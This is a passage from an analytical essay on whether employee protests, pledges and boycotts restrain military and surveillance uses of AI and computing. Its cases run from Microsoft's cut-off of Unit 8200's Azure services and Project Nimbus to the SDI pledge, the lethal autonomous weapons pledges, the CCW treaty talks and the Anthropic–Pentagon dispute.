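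Before that, the unit could keep the phone calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it classed as suspects. With Azure, it began keeping the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank, and several sources gave the goal as "a million calls an hour". By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the documents don't show how much of it was Unit 8200's. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians, and that Nadella had been in the meeting for only ten minutes.

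The sources disagreed about how much the unit needed Microsoft. Some said the army's own servers could never have held so much audio. One person familiar with the project said buying servers and processors would have been significantly cheaper than moving the data to Microsoft, and another described "cloud" and "Microsoft" as buzzwords that helped Sariel win a huge budget. If these two were right, Azure gave the unit speed and convenience, but the unit could have managed without any cloud company given time to build its own storage.

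Microsoft opened a formal review on 15 August. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting elements of the Guardian's reporting. He said it had therefore disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that Israeli newspapers called the move the first time a major American technology company had openly imposed sanctions on Israel.

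By then the recordings had probably gone. According to the Guardian's follow-up report, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Unit 8200 appeared to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources told the paper that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Unnamed officials in the Israeli military (IDF) told local reporters that the unit had expected the cut-off and backed up its data, and that there was "no damage to the operational capabilities of the IDF".

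Officials would have reason to say this even if it were false. The military had also said in August that Microsoft was not storing or processing data for it, which is hard to reconcile with needing to back that data up. Still, the unit had seven weeks between the article and the cut-off, and a sudden loss of access in August would have been far more disruptive. Amazon has never confirmed that it took the recordings. Microsoft's final account of the affair, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (mid-2026), mentions an apparent plan to move the data to a competing cloud platform, but it cites only public reporting, so it doesn't independently confirm the Guardian's sources.

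*Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, a May 2026 article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, cites estimates that the military's computing units had recently moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. Microsoft kept little beyond basic products such as desktop software. Its contract with the defence ministry comes up for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale.

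"Replaced" is therefore the most likely outcome, with little or no delay to the storage of calls. The effect on the AI services is harder to judge because nobody has said publicly which ones the unit lost or how quickly it found others. The unit seems to have moved the calls to a company that has announced no limits on storing them, so the case probably does not count as "restricted", which would require the unit to have kept storing calls under limits that Microsoft enforced.

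Berger is more hopeful, arguing that an outside company that can switch off the infrastructure may be one of the few checks left on an intelligence agency. Courts tend to defer to governments on national security, and an agency that has just failed to foresee a catastrophe, as Unit 8200 did before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, will be tempted to collect everything. Berger adds that this check could defeat itself, because security agencies may stop relying on private firms, especially foreign ones, if companies use this power often. Globes describes a milder version of that outcome, in which the customer keeps using foreign clouds but chooses providers that would find it harder to withdraw.

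### How much the staff achieved at Microsoft

Microsoft employees had been protesting for about a year before the cut-off, mostly through a group called No Azure for Apartheid. Microsoft fired one of the group's founders, Hossam Nasr, the day after he organised a vigil for Palestinians on the company's campus in October 2024. In May 2025 an engineer, Joe Lopez, interrupted Nadella's speech at the annual developer conference, and Microsoft fired him too. By late September it had dismissed at least five protesters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s access to some cloud services* (2025).

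A year of protest led to a review that cleared Microsoft. Microsoft (2025) said in May that it had heard concerns from employees and the public, had interviewed dozens of staff, and had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or in the government clouds that Israel bought from other companies. Microsoft opened a second review nine days after the August article and cut off the services less than six weeks later.

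That timing strongly suggests that press coverage was the immediate cause. Smith thanked the Guardian and said that some of its sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not get without breaking its promise not to look at customers' content. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), by the business and human rights think tank IHRB, also argues that journalism and the legal review that followed triggered Microsoft's action, and that internal criticism did not. It adds that the first review had cleared the company partly because the best-informed people told the reviewers less than anyone else did.

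Some of the credit still belongs to people inside Microsoft. The journalists relied on leaked internal documents and sources among its employees, and might have had no story without them. Nobody knows whether the leakers were involved in the protests, but they too were employees defying Microsoft. The protests also led Microsoft to say publicly that it had found nothing wrong, which made the August revelations much more embarrassing. And Microsoft had a motive to thank a newspaper rather than the protesters, since it was firing them and, in August, asking the police to remove them from its headquarters.

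In July 2025, 60 investors who together held $80 million in shares also asked Microsoft to review how it prevents customers from misusing its AI tools. Legal risk may have influenced Microsoft more than either group did. The recordings were stored on servers in the European Union, and Globes reported that Microsoft feared legal and regulatory trouble there. Israel's justice ministry had warned in 2022 that European laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel.

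Hardly any of this pressure came from engineers refusing to do the work. According to +972 Magazine, a dedicated Microsoft team worked with Unit 8200 daily. Some of the team were veterans of the unit, which one intelligence source said made working together "much easier". The people best placed to delay the project by refusing were therefore among the least likely to object to it. Most of the protesters could only embarrass Microsoft, and its work for the unit did not slow down when they left.

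The organisers claim more. Lazare's *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* quotes Nasr calling the May 2026 departure of Microsoft's Israel chief, Alon Haimovich, a "direct result of the organizing work we are doing". Haimovich left after investigators from headquarters looked into how the Israeli office had handled its defence business. Several managers in the office's governance department also left, and Microsoft put its French branch in charge of the office. The investigation followed from the events of 2025, so the campaign contributed, but Nasr's claim leaves out the part played by newspapers and lawyers.

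Lazare also describes an older case that some technology workers treat as a model. In 1970 Black employees at Polaroid discovered that South Africa's government was using the company's equipment to make the passbooks that enforced apartheid, and they called for a boycott. Polaroid responded in 1971 with promises about wages and education for Black South Africans. It stayed in the country until 1977, when the Boston Globe revealed that it had still been selling to the government. As at Microsoft, a staff campaign had made the business relationship a potential scandal, and a newspaper report then set off that scandal. The process took seven years at Polaroid and about a year at Microsoft.

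The lasting changes at Microsoft are mostly procedural. The company says it will now review national security contracts more carefully before signing them and periodically check how its rules apply as circumstances change. Employees can anonymously report concerns about how its technology is used. Microsoft has kept selling software, cloud and AI services to Israel's defence ministry. EFF, an American digital rights group, and five other organisations called the September decision a positive step but asked Microsoft to publish its full findings. They pointed out that the law firm conducting the second review had also conducted the first, which found nothing.

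### Project Nimbus

Microsoft was free to withdraw partly because it had lost the competition for Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to Israel's government, including the defence establishment. Israel chose Google and Amazon in 2021. The contract reportedly forbids the two companies to deny service to particular government bodies or to stop because of a boycott. Globes describes Microsoft as the only one of the three big cloud companies without a special agreement of this kind.

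Hundreds of Google and Amazon workers have signed letters or joined demonstrations against Nimbus since 2021, many through a campaign called No Tech for Apartheid. They warned that the contract would help Israel monitor Palestinians and expand its settlements. Google says the contract covers civilian work, such as health and education, and does not involve highly sensitive or classified workloads. But a 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call found that the Israeli military was storing information in Amazon's cloud, and military sources said this information had occasionally helped to confirm airstrikes. Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins in 2024, and both companies still provide the service.

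The Pentagon relied on finding another contractor for Maven. Israel used the Nimbus terms to try to ensure that it would never have to look for one. Employees can still resign, but the protesters can't easily get the company to leave, which Google's staff managed with Maven in 2018. Google could let the 18-month Maven contract run out. Nimbus runs for seven years, with options to extend it to as many as 23, so a company that wanted to leave the same way would have to wait until about 2028.

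The full terms and the penalties for breaking them aren't public. Such a clause may also be a convenient excuse for companies that want to keep the business. When EFF asked Google and Amazon how they were keeping their human rights promises, Google gave no substantive answer and Amazon did not acknowledge the request.

Unit 8200 may have moved its recordings to Amazon, which had already promised Israel not to cut off a government body. If it did, the success of Microsoft's objectors helped make the next group's task harder than the one they had faced.

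### The conditions under which contestation succeeds

The most systematic evidence on when such campaigns work comes from Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of things that have gone wrong with AI, for words such as "petition" and "strike", and added cases from earlier studies and the news. Of the 87 candidates, they kept 43 in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable organisation. Three researchers then coded who had protested, how the organisation had responded and what had changed. The team stopped adding cases when further ones showed nothing new, so the sample is good for finding patterns but not for estimating how often protest succeeds in general.

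Five factors account for the patterns. The table compares Nimbus, one of the 43 cases, to Microsoft's dealings with Unit 8200, which are outside that set.

| Factor | What tends to help | Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Project Nimbus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution and tangibility of harm | Evidence ties a specific harm to a specific organisation | Leaked documents described the unit's use of Azure | Workers were warning mostly about future misuse |
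| Coalition and visibility | Several groups press the same demand in public | Staff, investors, rights groups and three news outlets | Staff and outside campaigners |
| Costs and available alternatives | Giving way is cheap for the organisation | Microsoft could drop some services and keep the customer | Leaving would mean breaking a $1.2 billion contract |
| Enforcement and jurisdiction | Someone has the power to compel a change | Its own terms of service, with European law behind them | The contract protects the customer |
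| Problem definition and framing | The demand fits the change that protesters want | A breach of a rule Microsoft already had | An end to the whole contract |

Pi and colleagues found that strength in one factor can't make up for weakness in another. A large coalition achieves little if nobody can enforce the change, and clear proof of harm may not be enough if the organisation has no workable alternative. Proof of harm matters most early on, and enforcement matters most after the protesters have won a ruling or a promise. Four of the quickest successes combined tangible harm, a clear culprit and an alternative that was easy to adopt. In Britain in 2020, for instance, the government dropped an algorithm that had marked down nearly 40% of A-level grades and went back to teachers' assessments within days.

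The A-level case also shows why lessons from civilian AI transfer badly to the military. Teachers' assessments could provide grades without the algorithm, which helped the students get rid of it. When an intelligence agency has a ready alternative, it is usually another supplier of the same technology. Amazon's cloud may have made it easier for Microsoft to give way, because the customer would still have a supplier, but that also meant Microsoft's decision achieved less. An alternative helps objectors stop a deployment only if it serves the user's purpose without the capability they object to.

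The study records Maven as a case of abandonment that concluded within a year, and cites it as an example of employees halting a contract. That is accurate about Google, but the Pentagon never abandoned Maven. Only two of the 43 cases, Nimbus and Maven, are military contracts, so the sample offers little direct evidence about whether a protest can deprive an army of a capability.

Even on the study's more generous count, 16 of the 43 cases ended at least partly in abandonment and 16 were still unresolved in 2026, with two cases in both groups. Success was often partial, and sometimes it did not last. In 2017, five years after disabled people first sued over a formula that had cut their care budgets, Idaho agreed to replace it. A court found the state in contempt in 2025 because it still had not finished. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, but a 2024 lawsuit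 alleged that officers had evaded the ban by having others run the searches. In March 2024, the city's voters allowed the police to use new surveillance tools for up to a year before seeking approval.

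## The view that refusal works by setting norms: pledges against lethal autonomy

The campaigns against Dragonfly, the Taser drone and Microsoft's work for Unit 8200 each tried to stop a particular project. Most pledges don't target a specific project, so they withhold very little labour. Those who think pledges work anyway expect them to influence other people. If enough respected researchers declare a use of their work unacceptable, companies may hesitate to sell products for that use, officials may write rules about it, and governments may eventually ban it.

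A pledge can force officials to discuss an issue. It can also lead an army not to field a system, or to field it under limits. Campaigners sometimes present evidence of the first effect as evidence of the second. The first is much easier to show because resolutions and meetings leave records, while showing restraint requires knowing what the army would have done without the pledge.

### The pledge against Star Wars

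In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was soon better known as Star Wars. In spring 1985 its managers began recruiting university researchers, and about 3,000 inquired. James Ionson, who ran SDI's science office, said academics would add "prestige and credibility" and "influence the Congress to be more generous", according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*. MIT's president, Paul Gray, replied that his university "will not be so used", but he didn't forbid his staff to take the money.

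That June, two physicists at Cornell, Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright, began circulating a petition whose signatories promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". The excerpt published by the American Physical Society made Ionson's point that researchers who took part would "give legitimacy to this program" just when it needed prestigious institutions to win over Congress. David Mermin, also at Cornell, told Physics Today that "no set of disclaimers" could cancel the endorsement that each funding application implied. The organisers were therefore trying to withhold their reputations at least as much as their labour.

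By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the SDI pledge, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. According to a report from the time, quoted in the optics magazine OPN, 57% of professors in the top 20 physics departments had signed. No comparable share of AI researchers has ever promised to turn down a source of military money.

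SDI could do without most of the signatories' labour. Simon Worden, an SDI official, pointed out that very little of its research was basic. Industrial and government laboratories did much of the rest, and opponents there wrote to Congress instead of taking a pledge. These opponents seldom controlled where their funding came from, so refusing it could have meant resigning. The pledge was also stricter than most physicists' views. In a random survey of 549 physicists, 62% opposed deploying SDI systems and 23% were in favour, but 77% supported basic laboratory research on them.

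David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from an SDI advisory panel on 28 June 1985. He had worked on military software for years and had no general objection to weapons. He argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the program that would run the battle. In most engineering, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so engineers can test a design at some points and infer how it will behave in between. They can't rely on this with software, because a program can be in an enormous number of states and a small error can have any effect.

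Programmers make software reliable by testing it in realistic conditions and repairing it in use, and Parnas thought SDI ruled out both. Nobody could rehearse a full Soviet attack. The program would have to rely on assumptions about missiles and decoys that the enemy could invalidate on the day of the attack, and the war would be over before anyone could fix a mistake. An official panel, the Eastport Study Group, disagreed, concluding in *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986) that software for managing the battle was feasible.

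Parnas's objection was technical, so his resignation is only loosely a refusal of conscience. But it gave even members of Congress who liked SDI's aims a reason to doubt the program, which another signature on a petition could not do.

Congress repeatedly gave SDI about a quarter less than Reagan requested. He asked for $3.7 billion for 1986. Congress authorised $2.75 billion, and a House panel then voted for $2.5 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Panel Votes $2.5 Billion for 'Star Wars' Research*. For 1987, Congress cut his request from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion. In *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast*, Scribner expected a similar cut for 1988 and linked the cuts to SDI's declining technical credibility and to anger over the administration's reading of the 1972 missile defence treaty.

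The pledge can't have been the main cause of these cuts, because the 1986 cut was about as deep as the later ones and the pledge was then only months old. Funding also kept growing, though more slowly than Reagan wanted, and reached a record $4.15 billion for 1992. By then President Bush had scaled the programme down to a defence against a small number of missiles. *‘Star Wars’ Program Blooms as Cold War Fades* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reported that television pictures of Patriot missiles apparently hitting Iraqi Scuds had made missile defence popular.

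In May 1993 the defence secretary declared the end of the Star Wars era and renamed the organisation. By then the United States had spent more than $30 billion, according to GAO (1993). In *SMDC History*, an official Army account, Lang (2018) attributes the programme's end to the collapse of the Soviet Union. The US never fielded Reagan's shield, but the technical difficulty, the cost and the end of the Cold War are enough to explain why, without the pledge. The physicists did deny SDI the united scientific endorsement that Ionson had hoped for, but it is unknown how many votes this changed in Congress.

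### The 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge

AI researchers took up the method 30 years later. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, released an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. It called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The signatories feared that such weapons could become cheap enough to be "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed, including Stuart Russell, Yann LeCun and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many thousands of others also signed.

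The signatories asked governments to act but did not promise to refuse anything themselves. A signatory who later built an autonomous weapon would have been inconsistent without breaking a commitment.

The Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge, which the institute published in July 2018, went further. Its signatories promised not to help develop, make, sell or use lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support others who did. More than 160 companies and organisations and about 2,400 individuals had signed by its launch, including Musk, Google DeepMind and its three founders, University College London and the Canadian company Clearpath Robotics.

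The organisers set no penalty for breaking the pledge and created no body to check whether signatories kept it. Signatories who break it risk only embarrassment, and only if somebody notices. The pledge also covers only lethal autonomous weapons, so a signatory can supply software that finds targets in drone footage as long as a person decides whether to strike. It would have allowed Google's work on Maven, which the company had just agreed to give up.

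### What the signatories did next

Musk signed in both 2015 and 2018. His company xAI was one of the four AI developers that won Pentagon contracts in July 2025. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that xAI and SpaceX, which had merged, were competing in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Musk would be breaking the pledge if the swarms chose and attacked their own targets. If a person chose each target, he could say he had kept the pledge, although in 2015 he had asked governments to prevent an arms race in this kind of technology.

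When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained a promise that Google would not use its technology for military purposes. TIME reported that about 200 DeepMind staff signed a letter in May 2024 asking management to end contracts with military organisations, but Google carried on. DeepMind also develops the Gemini models on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. A chatbot for military staff isn't an autonomous weapon, and nobody has shown that DeepMind has worked on one, so it seems to have kept its pledge against autonomous weapons while becoming a military supplier.

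When Clearpath promised in 2014 not to make killer robots, it said it would still sell armed forces other autonomous machines, for example for logistics and reconnaissance. In 2022 Clearpath, Boston Dynamics and four other robot makers, including the Chinese company Unitree, also promised not to arm their general-purpose robots. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers on exercise in Cambodia with a rifle mounted on a robot dog that looked like one of Unitree's. Unitree denied selling to the Chinese military. A maker of cheap robots can keep this kind of promise and still have no control over whether buyers arm them.

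None of these cases is a clear breach, partly because the pledge asked for so little. The pledge may have deterred some people from working on autonomous weapons, but there is no good way to count them. People who disliked such weapons were more likely to sign, and would probably have avoided the work anyway.

### The KAIST boycott

The boycott of KAIST in April 2018 targeted a single university and threatened it with the loss of outside collaboration. In February the university and Hanwha Systems had opened a joint research centre for defence and AI, which a Korean newspaper described as joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wrote to KAIST for an explanation and received no reply. He then organised an open letter. The signatories said they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or contribute to any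 project involving it until its president gave an assurance that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

The president, Sung-Chul Shin, gave that assurance almost immediately. He said KAIST had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons and would do no research "counter to human dignity". Walsh and his colleagues called off the boycott on 9 April, less than a week after announcing it. That day, government experts began another round of UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

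KAIST kept the centre, and Shin's assurance did not require it to drop any of the four areas of work it had announced: command and decision systems, navigation for large unmanned submarines, aircraft training, and object recognition and tracking. The last is very close to what Maven did, and all but the aircraft training could contribute to an autonomous weapon that another organisation completed. Shin maintained that the centre had never meant to build such weapons. If that was true, the boycott produced a public promise but stopped nothing. The boycott may have stopped some weapons work if his claim was untrue, but neither side has ever described any.

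The researchers had no similar leverage over Hanwha, which did not depend on visiting professors. In 2015 Hanwha had bought Samsung's arms businesses, including the maker of a sentry gun for the border with North Korea. The gun could detect and track people by itself, but whether it could also fire by itself was disputed. Hanwha has since developed Arion-SMET, an armed ground robot that US forces tested in Hawaii in 2023. It can turn its gun towards the source of incoming fire, though Hanwha says a person decides whether to shoot. So the company continued to automate most of the steps before firing, which neither the boycott nor the pledge had ruled out.

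Hanwha has also responded to a much stronger norm, the one against cluster munitions. More than 100 countries have joined the 2008 treaty banning them, though South Korea hasn't. Norway's state pension fund refused to own Hanwha's shares because the company made these weapons, and in 2020 Hanwha separated that business from the group to remove the stigma. The norm changed Hanwha's behaviour even in a country outside the treaty, but in the terms used here the outcome was still "replaced", because the new owners carried on making the weapons.

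### Google's AI Principles

Google turned a staff protest into a company rule. On 7 June 2018, six days after Diane Greene told her division that the Maven contract would end, Sundar Pichai published principles for the company's use of AI. They included four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
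- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

The second exclusion was broader than the pledge that DeepMind signed a month later, because it also covered weapons under full human control. But Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The qualifications also left room for argument, since a cloud service has no main purpose and an image-recognition tool can find either a lost hiker or a target. Google reviewed difficult cases itself, and outsiders had no way to appeal.

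On 4 February 2025, Google removed all four exclusions from its principles. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote in a blog post explaining the change that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing for leadership in it, and that democracies should lead. They also wrote that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". Google now promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but no longer named anything it would refuse to build.

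Hassabis had signed the 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge. His blog post did not go back on either, because Google can make many kinds of weapon without making lethal autonomous ones. But the change shows how easily a norm can disappear when only one company maintains it. Google needed no one's permission to drop the exclusions, and its competitors had already loosened their own restrictions on military use. OpenAI had removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024, and Meta had opened its Llama models to US national security agencies that November.

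The exclusions probably restrained Google for some of those seven years. Google cited them when it withdrew from JEDI, though it also had commercial reasons, and staff could quote them when objecting to a contract, as DeepMind's protesters did in 2024. But no agency is known to have gone without a weapon or a surveillance system because of them. The clearest sign that excluding autonomous weapons still matters to a supplier now comes from another company, Anthropic, which insisted on that exclusion in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

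### The UN talks

Advocates of pledges never expected company rules to be enough, and the signatories in both 2015 and 2018 called for international law. The talks they hoped to influence take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons.

Researchers helped to put autonomous weapons on the CCW's agenda, but mostly before the open letter of July 2015. Four academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. In 2013 it published a call for a ban, signed by more than 270 scientists and engineers, and that year a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. CCW states held their first meeting on the subject in May 2014. The letter and the pledge brought publicity and some famous names to a process already under way.

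In 2023 the CCW states asked a group of government experts to formulate "elements of an instrument", leaving open whether it would be legally binding. By September 2025, 42 countries considered the group's draft a good enough basis for negotiations, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 29 October 2026 a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for the CCW to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

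The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. Its review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how supporters of a treaty gave up its main terms one after another, trying to win over the two countries.

| When | What states would agree to do |
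|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The experts will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward", according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

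Both reactions are reasonable. No earlier CCW conference had agreed to draw up an instrument on these weapons within a set period, but 12 years of talks have still produced no rule that armies must follow. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did with landmines and cluster munitions, and Jurist reports a count of 98 states that favour binding rules or are open to them. Such a treaty could stigmatise companies even in countries that don't join, as Hanwha's case suggests. But the countries that object most, including some of the leading developers of autonomous weapons, would probably not join.

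### US policy and the weapons in use

The Pentagon issued the main American rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, before any of the AI pledges, and revised it in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon may develop a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself if senior officials review and approve the design before formal development and again before fielding. The directive therefore doesn't require a human to approve each attack, although many people believe it does. Some weapons are exempt from the review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

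The protesters of 2018 may have had some influence on the revised directive. After the Maven revolt, the Pentagon asked an advisory board to draw up ethical principles for AI, adopted them in 2020, and wrote them into the directive in 2023. Among other things, they require AI to be traceable and governable, so that people can find out how it works and switch it off if it does something unintended. These requirements could well prevent accidents, but they don't rule out any type of weapon. The Pentagon doesn't publish a list of the weapons it has reviewed, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever rejected one.

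Some weapons that fit the definition of lethal autonomy are decades old. The Phalanx gun on American warships can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles without an order for each shot, and Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. Both target equipment, although a strike on a radar could kill its crew. The first widely reported use against people may have come in Libya in 2020. UN investigators wrote that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones there were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The investigators did not establish that the drones had killed anyone in that mode, and the manufacturer denied that the drones could choose targets.

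The war in Ukraine has made this technology much more common. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so both sides have fitted drones with software that can finish an attack alone. Usually the pilot picks the target and the software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, which does not meet the definition. A Ukrainian company, Saker, told New Scientist in 2023 that its drones had also found and struck targets without an operator, on a small scale. Stop Killer Robots, the successor to the 2013 campaign, told reporters after the Geneva conference that autonomous weapons technology "is being deployed on the battlefield", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Engineers in a country under invasion have strong reasons to build such drones, even if researchers elsewhere have pledged not to.

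Campaigners' favorite precedent is the ban on blinding lasers, which CCW states adopted in 1995, before any army had used them widely. The United States was developing such lasers and at first opposed the ban, but later reversed its position, so a norm can restrain even a powerful military under the same consensus rule. The Pentagon gave up little, however, because armies have many other ways to disable enemy soldiers. By contrast, a drone that keeps going after its pilot loses contact can destroy a tank that a jammed drone would miss, and no army that relies on such drones has yet agreed to give them up.

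## The views that refusal backfires, and that it is owed whatever its effect

A Ukrainian engineer who refused to write software for jam-resistant drones could leave soldiers with worse weapons against an invading army. Critics of refusal think American engineers are in a similar position, though the danger is further away. They usually accept that someone else will do the refused work, and argue that the result will be worse than if the objectors had done it. Some defenders of refusal accept the same prediction but conclude that a person may be morally obliged to refuse anyway.

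Robert Work, who had approved Project Maven as deputy defence secretary, made the critics' case in June 2018. He said Google's staff feared that their work might help to take lives, but "what if it saves American lives? 500 American lives?" (Defense One, *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work*, 2018). He argued that better analysis of drone footage could also prevent US forces from hitting the wrong people (Breaking Defense, *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?*, 2018). He accused the employees of creating "an enormous moral hazard for themselves" (Bloomberg, *Ex-Defense Official ‘Alarmed’ About Google Retreat From AI Plan*). He seems to have meant that they had avoided one moral risk by leaving other people to bear another.

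Work's figure of 500 was hypothetical. Christina Monaco, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, asked in reply at the same event, "how many lives do you save if you avoid an action?" Nobody has estimated either number.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

In February 2026 Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, objected that this was undemocratic. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

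1. Elected officials, and the agencies that answer to them, should decide what the military may do.
2. Their laws and regulations already deal with surveillance and autonomous weapons.
3. A supplier that adds its own limits is making policy without having been elected.
4. A company that sells AI to the military should therefore allow every lawful use.

Michael said no company should "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed" (his full remarks are in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026)). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a "God-complex" on X.

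The argument is strongest when the military depends on one supplier. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes defence leaders realising how indispensable Anthropic had become and what losing access would mean. Claude was then the only model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified networks. Voters can't remove a supplier as they can a government whose policies they dislike.

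Amodei accepts the first premise. Asked why Americans should trust a private company with these decisions, he said that in the long run "it is Congress's job" to make them, according to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. But he disputes that existing law is enough. The government can buy bulk data on Americans from private firms, including their locations and political affiliations, and use AI to build profiles from it. He said this was legal and "was just never useful before the era of AI".

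Amodei has an interest in the dispute, but others had noticed the gap before him. In 2022 an advisory panel told the Director of National Intelligence that US intelligence agencies were buying large amounts of such data, much of it sensitive. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to collect, but the Senate did not pass it. Michael's "robust set of laws about surveillance" may well protect people against wiretapping and still allow these purchases.

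The main rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own directive, which the department can rewrite without asking Congress. Michael offered to acknowledge the existing laws and policies in writing, but not to promise that the military would never use Claude for the two purposes. He explained in CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing." That may be reasonable, but he is asking for trust in officials on matters Congress hasn't settled, which is a weaker claim than saying Congress has already settled them.

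Under the third premise, refusing to sell something counts as a way of governing. Amodei replied that a private company can choose what it sells and the Pentagon can use another contractor. He also argued that Anthropic knows better than its customers what its models can do reliably, so a limit may be a judgement about the product rather than about military policy. Michael answered that a company can't sell AI to the Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, and then stop it doing "Department of War things".

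Michael's argument is stronger against a company that keeps selling but sets its own conditions than against an employee who resigns, since resigning sets no rule for anyone else. This is a problem for people who hope refusal can stop a deployment, because they need the refusing party to be hard to replace, and a refusal by such a party looks most like an unelected veto.

People can support military AI without taking Michael's side. Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, criticised the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, writing that "everyone loses in the end," according to Fortune (2026).

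### Whether less careful people take over

A critic can also argue, without appealing to democracy, that if someone is going to do the work, it should be the objectors, because they worry about harm and would build in safeguards that their replacements would leave out. Josh Marcuse, who ran an advisory board for the Pentagon, told the 2018 conference that the military wanted to be "safe practitioners" and needed the companies' help. Kirsten Cukor, who is married to Maven's former chief and dislikes war, came to accept his work for a similar reason. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor argued that if anyone is going to wage war, they should do it ethically, and that she believes her husband is ethical.

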